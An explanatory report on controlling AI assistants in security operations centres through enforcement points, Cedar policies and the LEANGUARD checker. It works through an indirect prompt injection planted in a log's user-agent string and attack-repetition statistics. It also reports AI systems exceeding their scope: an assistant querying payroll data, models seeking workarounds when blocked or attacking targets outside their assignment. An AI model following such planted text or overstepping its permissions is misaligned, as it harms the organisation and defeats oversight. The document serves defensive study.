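# External controls on tool calls, retrieval and data export in AI-assisted security operations

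## How AI assistants work in security operations

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks, investigate alerts and respond to attacks. Companies that sell software to these teams now sell AI assistants with it. Each assistant is a language model connected to security tools, and can search logs, look up a suspicious address or, in some installations, cut a computer off from the network. Vendors usually call it an agent. Microsoft was rolling out more than a dozen agents in November 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft unveils AI agents to automate security operations*. Google and CrowdStrike promoted comparable products during 2026.

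External controls are components outside the model that determine which of its requests are carried out, what material it receives and what information may leave. Designers disagree about what those components should be and how much a well-trained model needs them. They disagree because attackers write much of the material that a SOC assistant processes.

### What a SOC works with

An organisation's firewalls, servers, laptops and cloud accounts each keep a log of events such as logins and network connections. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects these logs in one place. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's official guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the platform compares incoming records with a baseline of ordinary activity, applies rules and filters, and raises an alert when something looks unusual. Analysts also query the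 SIEM themselves, for instance to find every machine that contacted a given address last week.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on endpoints, which are the laptops, servers and other devices on a network. It records which programs start, what files they touch and where they connect. It can also block a program or isolate the device, which usually means cutting every network connection except the one to the security team's console.

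Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run scripts, called playbooks, when certain events occur. A playbook might quarantine a machine, block traffic to an address and revoke a password, following steps its author set in advance. The Directorate warns that a badly configured platform can mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and disrupt a service that people need. This risk predates language models and also applies to an AI assistant with the same powers.

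Triage is the work of deciding which alerts are real. A SIEM with loose rules produces many false positives, which are alerts with no attack behind them, and analysts who spend all day reviewing them start to miss real alerts. Microsoft notes in the documentation for its Security Alert Triage Agent that alerts from different systems each need their own context and depth of investigation, which makes human triage slow and inconsistent. A language model suits triage because it can choose its next search based on the last result, whereas a conventional playbook follows a prepared list.

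### The loop from alert to report

Suppose that a workstation in a finance department, FIN-22, connects to a suspicious internet address. The SIEM raises an alert, and the alert starts an assistant that has five tools:

- `search_logs` runs a query on the SIEM and returns the matching records.
- `read_case_notes` returns what analysts have written about this case and earlier ones.
- `isolate_host` tells the EDR platform to cut a machine off from the network.
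- `block_address` adds a rule to the firewall.
- `send_report` sends a written report to whatever recipient the request names.

`search_logs` and `read_case_notes` are retrieval tools, which add material to the text that the model reads. `isolate_host` and `block_address` change the network. `send_report` is an export tool because it can send information outside the place where it is stored.

An ordinary program, which engineers often call a harness, surrounds the model. When the alert arrives, the harness combines the SOC's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the alert itself into one text. The model takes this text as input and generates more text. The output may include reasoning in plain sentences, for example that FIN-22 has never contacted this address before and that the next step is to find out which program opened the connection. The model then generates a tool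 call, which is a structured request that names an operation and its arguments. Here the operation is `search_logs`, and the arguments are host FIN-22 and the past 24 hours.

The harness recognises the request by its format and sends the query to the SIEM, using an account that the organisation created for the assistant. The SIEM returns, say, forty records. The harness adds them to the text and runs the model again on all of it. If the records point to an unfamiliar program in the downloads folder, the model may request `read_case_notes` to check whether analysts have seen the program before, and then `isolate_host`. This repeats until the model has written its report and makes no further requests.

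Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* documents a commercial version of this loop. By default Google's agent waits five minutes after an alert so that late events can arrive. It first checks whether the alert carries little risk, and if so it stops there. Otherwise it gathers context along several lines at once:

- It looks up domains, addresses and file hashes (short fingerprints of files) in threat databases.
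- It checks when each of them first appeared in the organisation's own records.
- It rebuilds the tree of processes to show which program started which.

The agent then looks for gaps in its findings, makes a new plan and runs more searches. It ends with a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level and an explanation. Google says investigations take 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

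In such a loop, the model only produces text. If it outputs a request to isolate the workstation FIN-22, the workstation stays online until the harness passes the request to the EDR platform and the EDR software acts on it. The password for that platform never needs to appear in the model's text. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) similarly divides a typical "AI analyst" into a language model, a set of tools that call other systems, and service accounts with real permissions.

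Commercial designs show the same division. Microsoft's product page for Perception, a system of cooperating security agents, lists the models, the harness and the "actuators", through which the agents act, as separate parts. Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted in July that Microsoft officials had given no specifics about how the actuators work.

Other software carries out the model's requests, so an enforcement point can be placed between the two. Every request must pass through this component, which can allow the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. It can decide from the tool name and arguments alone, without knowing why the model produced them. Errors in the final report are harder to catch this way. If the report given to an analyst wrongly lists FIN-22 as clean, no tool has malfunctioned, so a check on tool calls has nothing to block.

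### Instructions inside the evidence

Prompt injection occurs when a model reads text that no authorised person gave it as an instruction, and follows it as one. One of the forty records from FIN-22 contains an attempt. The record comes from the company's web proxy, the server that relays staff traffic to the internet, and includes a user-agent string, the text a program sends to identify itself to a website. Browsers send their name and version, but a program's author can put any text there. The string from the program on FIN-22 contains a claim that the traffic is part of an approved security test, followed by an instruction to send the case notes to an outside email address.

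The proxy correctly records the string unchanged. `search_logs` then returns it, and it enters the same text as the SOC's own instructions. Both the instructions the model should obey and the content it should only report are written as ordinary sentences. Markers can show the model who wrote each part, but only the model's training can make it respect them. Patel says traditional input validation, which checks that data have the expected form, often falls short because instructions and context are mixed in this way.

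Security data are unusually exposed to text written by attackers because a SOC collects them to record what outsiders do. A failed login can leave the attempted username in the log, so an attacker who never gets in can still write there. Attackers can also write email subjects and web addresses from outside, and an intruder who does get in can choose file names and type command lines. Slides from a 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference add scheduled tasks, which make a computer run a program at a set time. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls planting text this way passive prompt injection. The attacker does not need to converse with the model, since the text can stay in the logs until an assistant retrieves it.

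An assistant that summarises a company's ordinary documents will occasionally meet hostile text, but a SOC assistant is more exposed to it because it receives records that looked suspicious. Microsoft's triage agent handles emails that staff have reported as phishing, and it needs permission to read their content. Google's agent analyses command lines from the machines under investigation.

A SOC also can't simply strip out the suspicious text. Kim, Kim and Min, who tested a language model on forensic evidence, observe that such text is both evidence to analyse and a potential source of instructions. The odd sentence in the user-agent string is a good clue that something is wrong with FIN-22, and a filter would remove it. How often a model follows instructions in such text depends heavily on the kind of attack and the defences around the model.

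### Hostile text, honest error and exceeded scope

The planted sentence could lead the assistant to request `send_report` with the attacker's address. The model can also do damage when nobody has tried to mislead it.

Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating things that have no basis in their material. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* lists hallucination and prompt injection among the risks of using AI in security work. Poor data can also cause errors. The Directorate's SIEM guidance gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, the machines that manage user accounts, and so cannot see events on the other two. It also mentions that one log source may label an address `src_ip` while another uses `sourceAddress`. An assistant that searches under only one label could miss part of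 the traffic and wrongly report that no other machine contacted the suspicious address. It could also isolate the wrong workstation if the network has since given FIN-22's old address to another machine.

A model can also exceed its assigned scope. Patel describes a large financial services firm whose assistant queried HR and payroll data during a phishing investigation to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved that scope, and the firm learned of it only from a later audit. Patel blames a vague prompt and overly broad access. He does not name the firm or reproduce the queries, so his account illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs. No attacker was involved, and Patel reports no errors in the data the assistant retrieved.

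The causes need different remedies. Training a model to ignore commands in log fields does not help when a field is mislabelled. Narrower permissions would have prevented access to the payroll data, but an assistant that legitimately has `isolate_host` can still use it on the wrong machine. An enforcement point that receives only the request may be unable to distinguish these causes, because a call to isolate a healthy server looks the same whether a forged log entry or a misread timestamp led to it.

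Business Standard reports that Microsoft advises treating agents like digital insiders, because they make mistakes and because attackers may manipulate them or compromise their access. Compromised access is a somewhat separate risk, since an attacker with the assistant's credentials could connect to the SIEM directly, without using the model.

### What the products may do

In late 2026, vendors differ in how far they let AI assistants go beyond reading data to taking action. The tools that Google Cloud lists for its triage agent only search and analyse, and the agent suggests next steps for analysts to follow up. Google is moving beyond suggestions. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), two Google executives, write in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that the agent has investigated over five million alerts and can help automate alert closure and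 remediation. They also describe a preview feature that combines AI agents with deterministic playbooks, which are scripts that run the same way every time, while analysts keep control of high-impact actions.

Microsoft's triage agent resolves alerts on its own when it classifies them as false positives, and leaves incidents open for an analyst when it classifies the alerts as real. For cloud alerts, its permissions let it read security data and manage alerts, but do not let it isolate a machine. Microsoft recommends following the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task requires.

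Once the agent resolves an alert, it is no longer queued for an analyst to review. An attacker could therefore plant a sentence about an "approved test" that leads the agent to resolve a genuine alert, without the agent calling any forbidden tool. Microsoft (2026) claims that the agent can now triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, its security suite.

Perception, which became generally available in November 2026, does more of the work of responding to incidents. Its investigation agent reconstructs the timeline of an attack and recommends measures such as containing an account or isolating a device, and the security team approves critical actions. Playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets conditions set by the organisation, though Business Standard reports that teams must approve high-impact actions. Customers are largely responsible for deciding which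 actions count as high-impact. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* said of the earlier version that customers would have to establish what needs approval and how narrowly they can restrict each agent.

CrowdStrike (2026) describes the widest range of autonomy. Its agents deliver a verdict together with staged response actions, and customers choose how much autonomy each workflow has, from requiring human approval to fully autonomous execution. For FIN-22, one customer's assistant might queue the isolation for an analyst while another's carries it out immediately. The source is a press release that covers some features CrowdStrike had not yet released, so it is better evidence of what the company intends to allow than of what its customers have enabled.

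Vendors argue that security agents need autonomy because attacks move quickly. Microsoft describes recent phishing activity that grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes, whereas a comparable campaign a year earlier took roughly fourteen days. An approval that waits in a queue for an hour does little against an attack that fast. The Australian Signals Directorate nevertheless advises organisations to require human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Read literally, this would include resolving an alert, which Microsoft's agent does unaided.

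### Who decides?

When the assistant working on FIN-22 requests `isolate_host`, or `send_report` with an outside address, the organisation needs a way to decide whether to allow the request. It could leave the decision to the model itself, on the view that good training will lead the model to ignore the planted sentence and keep to its task. It could use a fixed policy, a set of machine-checked rules that could refuse every recipient outside the organisation, regardless of the reasoning behind the request. A second model could check the request against the original task and block it if the two do not fit. Or the request could wait for a person, who may know that the finance department closes its books tonight and needs the workstation.

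## The view that the model can police itself

The first argument for leaving the decision to the model is that it has more context than an external control. By the time an assistant requests `isolate_host` for FIN-22, the model has processed the alert, forty log records, the case notes and the SOC's standing instructions. An enforcement point that receives only the request cannot determine whether the outside address in a `send_report` call belongs to an attacker or to a contractor the SOC hired last week to help with the incident.

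Supporters also doubt that anyone can write adequate rules in advance, because an investigation changes direction with each finding. A rule against sending anything to outside recipients would stop the instruction planted in the user-agent string, but it would also stop a legitimate report to the contractor. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, that training aims at "judgment that generalizes to new situations". It argues that a well-aligned model "should just know that certain actions are inappropriate" even where nothing blocks them.

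OpenAI tested this restraint with very difficult hacking exercises, in which a model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden string. The testers planted a second string outside the target, in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the planted location in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not built training exercises for this situation, so the result is some evidence that restraint carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Astra showed less restraint in a test with ordinary office work. When an error message or a content restriction blocked it, Astra still looked for a workaround in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

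### Training and prompting defences

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The operator's standing instructions come first and the user's requests second, while text that a tool returns has no authority of its own. In training, developers give the model conflicting instructions, for instance by placing an order inside a web page, and reward it for following the higher-ranking one. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override the operator a direct injection, and an order hidden in third-party content an indirect injection. The sentence in FIN-22's user-agent string is an indirect injection, and a model that has learned the ranking should treat it as data.

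Adversarial training supplies hostile examples in bulk. OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, and trained it alongside a set of defending models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could score well by refusing all work. An early attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the reasoning a model writes before it answers, succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10%. OpenAI found no loss of capability and no rise in needless refusals.

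Training a model on more attacks does not always make it harder to hijack. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained one version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 7,132 working attacks from one automated tool, and another version on 4,282 from a second tool. They then tested both versions against three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most successful attack hijacked the version trained on more attacks in 19 tasks, and the other version in 11. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers' partial explanation is that a tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so the model trains on thousands of copies of a few tricks.

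Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the hardened Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. PromptGuard, a separate detector that discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more than PIPETTE under one attack, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of its tasks. This supports the case for a well-trained model, especially in a SOC, where the suspicious document is often the evidence.

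The harness can help by marking untrusted text. It might put a distinctive marker around each log record, or repeat one throughout the record, while the standing instructions tell the model never to follow orders in marked text. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking still depends on the model's training, and attackers write text that looks authoritative. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the security firm Gray Swan, warned in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

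Operators can also specify when the model must stop and ask. OpenAI tested such a confirmation policy in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks did not improve (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). The better-trained model seems to have gained little from prompting, though it still made some errors.

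Structured output limits what the model can write. For triage, the harness might accept only a verdict from a fixed list, a confidence level and the identifiers of the supporting records. The model then has no field in which to request that the case notes be emailed. It can still choose "false positive" because of an instruction in a log entry, and only experiments on security assistants can show how often that happens.

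### What developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both publish results on an indirect-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that collects attacks through public contests with prize money. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government AI institutes helped write a paper describing a large contest of this kind (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

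The test of GPT-6 Astra used 1,810 curated attacks on coding, computer use and tool use. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had its safeguards enabled during the test, so the figure does not isolate the effect of its training. On OpenAI's own indirect attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts, up from 96.23%. GPT-Red generates those attacks, and OpenAI also trains Astra against GPT-Red, which may inflate the result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use.

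Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are lower. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. A direct comparison with Astra would be unreliable because the two companies' tests must have differed in their attacks or settings: Anthropic gives GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% within 15 attempts, where OpenAI gives it 27.0%.

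The Opus 5 figures also do not carry over to its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. In Gray Swan's own December 2026 tests, which the firm says it funds independently, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.3% within 15 attacks. iAfrica places Anthropic's models close behind but gives no separate figure for Opus 5.5. Nvidia's openly downloadable Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 94.3%. A SOC that runs an open model on its own machines, perhaps to keep its logs in-house, cannot assume that the model will resist attacks as well as OpenAI and Anthropic report for theirs.

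In tests of agents that operate a web browser, newer models resisted attacks better, but added safeguards had the larger effect. VentureBeat reports that, with reasoning switched on and no safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Adding safeguards reduced the Opus 4.8 rate to 0.5%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a stronger result for Opus 5, with no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if real attacks resemble those in the test, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

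Neither developer presents training alone as sufficient. OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" but adds monitoring to all of Astra's external tool use, and it warns in its system card that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, says the success rate of prompt injection drops to about zero when strong alignment is combined with injection probes and Auto Mode, a setting of the company's coding agent.

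### Why a low failure rate is not a bound

A bound would be a limit that holds however long an attacker keeps trying. A measured failure rate gives no such limit. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

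1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 200, this is about 63%. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, it would still be about 33% after 200 attempts.

Treating attempts as independent is a simplification, and published results show how misleading it can be. The last column below shows what the formula gives for each single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | Source | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Formula |
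|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | Schneier | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | Schneier | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

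The measured rates rise with repetition, but more slowly than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If attacks succeed a quarter of the time in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate per attempt is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts on each scenario would break only about 2% of them. In the constrained coding environment that VentureBeat describes, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed.

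Dependence can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure. Help Net Security reports that ready-made attacks almost never worked against PIPETTE-trained agents, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. Cisco found a similar effect in conversations, where success against Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 3.6% with a single message to 16.2% over several turns, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Cisco, which sells security products, concluded that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". Unlike Cisco's attackers, someone who plants text in a log usually can't read the model's replies, though they may be able to practice against the same commercial model beforehand.

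An attacker can plant instructions in the logs with little effort, for example by sending 200 failed logins with a different instruction in each username field. If all 200 appear in a single search result, they are not 200 separate trials, because the model processes them together. However, an attacker who can trigger alerts can also trigger new runs. Repetition carries some risk for the attacker, since a person may notice the odd usernames.

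Attackers already reuse the text they plant on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Forcepoint, a security company, found the same injection templates on multiple domains. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in its February 2026 scan than in November 2025. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But because attackers share templates, one wording that works could reach many organisations whose assistants run on the same model, and those assistants would then fail together.

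### Microsoft's comparison with external checks

Microsoft compared written instructions with an external check when it introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit, software that evaluates each tool call against fixed rules before the call runs. Its internal benchmark had 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, covering the ten risks for AI agents listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Microsoft recorded a policy violation rate of 26.67% when the model had only safety instructions in its prompt. The company describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which fits 12 of the 45. The *Agent Governance Toolkit* documentation gives a rate of 0.00% with external enforcement.

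Microsoft has a commercial interest in this result. The toolkit is free and open source, but the company sells security controls for AI agents to the same customers. The benchmark is also small, and the announcement does not name the model tested, so 26.67% is a poor guide to how a current model with strong training against prompt injection would behave.

If a violation means a call that the rules forbid, a rule checker that works correctly and sees every call will score zero violations almost by definition. This is an advantage over an instruction that the model may or may not follow, because the result does not depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is. But a score of zero does not establish that the rules forbid the right calls, and neither percentage measures how many of the 15 valid requests the toolkit would have refused. Microsoft also acknowledges that the toolkit judges calls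 one at a time and does not yet detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls.

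## The view that a fixed policy must decide every tool call

Supporters of a fixed policy argue from the fact that a working rule checker, almost by definition, allows no tool calls that break its rules. In their design, the model only proposes calls. Separate software, which the model cannot alter, checks each request against rules that people wrote in advance and decides whether to carry it out. Even if the sentence in FIN-22's user-agent string completely misleads the model, a rule against sending data to outside recipients still keeps the case notes from the attacker.

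Microsoft backed this principle in October 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* quotes a blog post by Nadim Abdo, the company's corporate vice president for identity and network access: "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." Abdo wants to keep the controls on a model's access, actions and continued operation where the model cannot tamper with them.

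Microsoft profits if customers accept this view. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* reports that the company announced new features for Perception and for Microsoft 365 E7, which includes Agent 365, on the same day. The technical reason behind the statement is that a model's input mixes instructions and data. This reason does not depend on those products, and Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) gave it a year earlier.

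Microsoft's own design mixes fixed rules with changing ones. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes deterministic controls around the model and permissions that cover one approved task and expire when it ends. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) adds that Microsoft also scores each agent's risk continuously and adjusts its permissions to match, for example by letting it read data but not write it. Such a system's decisions are harder to predict than those of a rule that depends only on the request and the organisation's records.

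### The reference monitor

The principle is much older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on the problem. The panel worried most about a malicious user who could write and run programs on the shared machine and use them to attack the operating system that was supposed to enforce the rules. An attacker who plants text in a SOC's logs poses a similar problem.

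Anderson argued that a "tiger team" attacking a system could reveal a flaw by breaking in, but that its failure to break in showed nothing about the system's security, because the result depended heavily on who was on the team. The same objection applies to the browser tests in which no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5.

Security engineers call the component that came out of this work a reference monitor. It sits between programs and whatever they want to use, and it has to meet three requirements:

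- It checks every request, with no way around it.
- The programs it controls cannot tamper with it.
- It is simple enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

For the assistant on FIN-22, the first requirement means no other tool can reach the EDR platform unchecked. The second covers the rule files and the records the rules depend on. If the assistant can edit the asset register, it can relabel a critical server as an ordinary laptop and then isolate it. The third requirement is the main argument for rules over a second language model, since nobody can read a model's weights and list the requests it will approve.

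Anderson also warned that retrofitting has little chance of making a system secure. An organisation that places an enforcement point in front of an existing EDR platform is attempting something close to a retrofit. The platform still accepts commands from its own console and from any program with a valid key, so the organisation must keep those routes closed to the assistant.

### From request to decision

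The first step is to make requests typed, so that each operation has a fixed list of fields and each field accepts only certain values. For example, `isolate_host` might take one machine name and one case number. A request to isolate "FIN-22 and anything else that looks infected" then fails before any rule runs, because the text is not a machine name.

The enforcement point then checks the arguments. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which documents a service that controls agents' access to tools, gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of $500 or less. The sample rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so the service would refuse John a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but a rule checker enforces rules as written, including any mistakes in them.

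Some rules need facts that the request does not contain, such as how critical a machine is or whether a case is open. The enforcement point should look these up in the organisation's own systems. If it relies on the model for them, a planted sentence that makes the model report a false fact can also make the check give the wrong result.

It then allows the request, denies it or escalates it by holding it until a person decides. The rules should also determine when to escalate. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* quotes Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report as calling overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", partly because the system under attack often decides whether to call in a person. An assistant misled by the "approved security test" story would have no reason to escalate.

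The enforcement point holds the credentials, such as the key to the EDR platform, and attaches them only to requests it has allowed. An attacker therefore cannot get the key by persuading the model to print it, and the model cannot use it to contact the platform directly. In Microsoft's version, according to Help Net Security, agents also have identities separate from those of the employees they work for, and no agent can obtain authority that its user lacks. Microsoft also advises developers to give each agent narrow responsibilities and isolated permissions. A SOC could do this by letting one agent read logs and another isolate machines.

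### Default deny in Cedar

Cedar is a language for writing access rules, and AWS uses it to control agents' tool calls. A Cedar request names who is asking (the principal), what they want to do (the action), what they want to do it to (the resource) and any further details (the context). Each rule either permits or forbids. Cedar's documentation describes how the engine combines them:

1. If any forbid rule matches, it denies the request.
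2. Otherwise, if any permit rule matches, it allows the request.
3. If nothing matches, it denies the request.

The last step denies by default, so an operation that the rule writers didn't anticipate stays unavailable, whereas a list of banned operations would let it through. The first step ensures that a broad permit added later cannot accidentally cancel an existing prohibition. AWS says it has used automated reasoning to prove that the engine has both properties and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

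If a rule fails to evaluate, for instance because it tests missing data, Cedar skips it and decides using the others. Its designers considered denying the request instead, but they worried that an application running well on 100 rules would refuse everything if the 101st contained an error. An application can still refuse the request after reading the error report that comes with the decision.

Skipping a broken permit is safe, because the request then has one fewer reason to pass. Skipping a broken prohibition may not be. Suppose a SOC ranks its machines in tiers, with Tier 0 for the most critical, and writes this rule:

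```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"isolate_host", resource)
when { resource.tier == 0 };
```

If the machine has no recorded tier, the condition raises an error and the engine ignores the prohibition. Any general permit for `isolate_host` then allows the isolation. The SOC can avoid this by putting the test in the permit, so that the assistant may isolate only machines with a tier of 2 or higher. If the tier is missing, the permit then does not apply and the engine denies the call by default.

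### LEANGUARD's stricter rule

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, chose to deny on error. Their system checks tool calls against rules written in Lean 4, a programming language in which authors can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. It has three kinds of rule. A permit marks a class of action as authorised, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks the action outright. For a request with context *c*, which includes the arguments, the relevant facts and the history of earlier calls, the decision is:

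allow ⇔ (some permit *p*(*c*) is true) ∧ (every requirement *r*(*c*) is true) ∧ (every forbid *f*(*c*) is false) ∧ (evaluation raised no error)

The last condition matters most for prohibitions. Without it, a program that could not find a machine's tier could treat that machine as outside Tier 0.

The facts in *c* come from a snapshot of the real system, and text returned by a tool never counts as evidence. A statement in a log entry that the security team has approved a test therefore cannot satisfy a rule that requires approval. Approval must come through a separate trusted channel. Each approval covers one exact action with its arguments, expires if the relevant facts change, and can be used only once.

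Rules can also depend on what the assistant has already done. A SOC could require the assistant to search a machine's logs before isolating it, or limit it to isolating each machine once per case. LEANGUARD records a call as used before the tool runs, so if the EDR platform times out and nobody knows whether the isolation worked, the assistant can't simply try again.

Sankar and colleagues prove that whenever LEANGUARD allows a call, the call satisfies a separate mathematical definition of the policy. In practice, the guarantee holds only if the facts are accurate and every call with consequences passes through the check. The proof does not show whether the policy is sensible.

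### Four requests under the same rules

Suppose the SOC adopts three rules for its assistant:

- **Permit:** the assistant may isolate a machine while a case is open.
- **Requirement:** the EDR platform's own records must show the machine contacting a suspicious address within the past hour.
- **Forbid:** the assistant may not isolate a machine that the asset register places in Tier 0.

Cedar has no separate category for requirements, but an author can write a requirement as a prohibition that applies unless the condition holds. The table shows how both systems handle four requests, with an open case and matching EDR records for each of the three machines.

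| Request | Permit | Requirement | Forbid | LEANGUARD | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate FIN-22, a Tier 3 workstation | applies | holds | does not apply | allow | allow |
| Isolate DC-01, a Tier 0 domain controller | applies | holds | applies | deny | deny |
| Isolate LAB-9, missing from the register | applies | holds | error | deny | **allow** |
| Run a shell command, with no tool registered for it | none | not reached | not reached | deny | deny |

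A domain controller is a server that checks logins for a Windows network. Isolating DC-01 could stop the whole company from logging in, so the rule blocks this even when the evidence is good. An analyst who knows that the server is infected can still use the console to isolate it.

LAB-9 might be a new laptop that nobody has registered yet, or a device that an intruder has plugged in. LEANGUARD's denial protects the machine if it is an important server, but leaves it connected if it is the intruder's. Escalating the request to a person suits this case better than refusing it, but neither engine has a third verdict, so the software around it would have to handle the escalation. The Cedar result follows from the way this SOC wrote its rules, and moving the tier test into the permit would change the result to a denial.

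The shell command fails because no permit covers it. A shell accepts almost any instruction to the operating system, including one that disconnects DC-01, so a permit for "run a command" would undo the prohibition in the second row. LEANGUARD also blocks a registered tool when it cannot determine what a call would do. In one set of attack tests by Sankar and colleagues, such tools accounted for 13% of the calls that LEANGUARD stopped. A SOC that needs something from the shell can usually register a narrower tool, such as one that lists the processes on a named machine.

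### How LEANGUARD performed

Sankar and colleagues first tested LEANGUARD on 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, using five Qwen models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. Without LEANGUARD, the models made at least 33 calls that broke the policy and changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With it, they made none, as its design guarantees. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LEANGUARD reported only that a call had not run. When it also gave the broken rule and a suggested remedy, success was 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be due to chance.

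Explaining a denial occasionally helps a model recover. Models later completed 9.1% of the actions that LEANGUARD had denied with an explanation, compared with 5.5% of those it had denied without one. The team also wrote a search that looks for a small change to make a denied call acceptable and proves that the policy allows the changed call. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the search can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40, provided the task permits a smaller amount. The search repaired 88 of 252 suitable denials, typically in 2 milliseconds, but the team ran it only on recordings.

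The second test used deliberate attacks. Attacks in the user's own instructions succeeded in 57.9% of unprotected runs and 5.9% of protected ones. For attacks hidden in outside material, the route that matters most in a SOC, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. LEANGUARD allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded, and the harm was in the text the model wrote.

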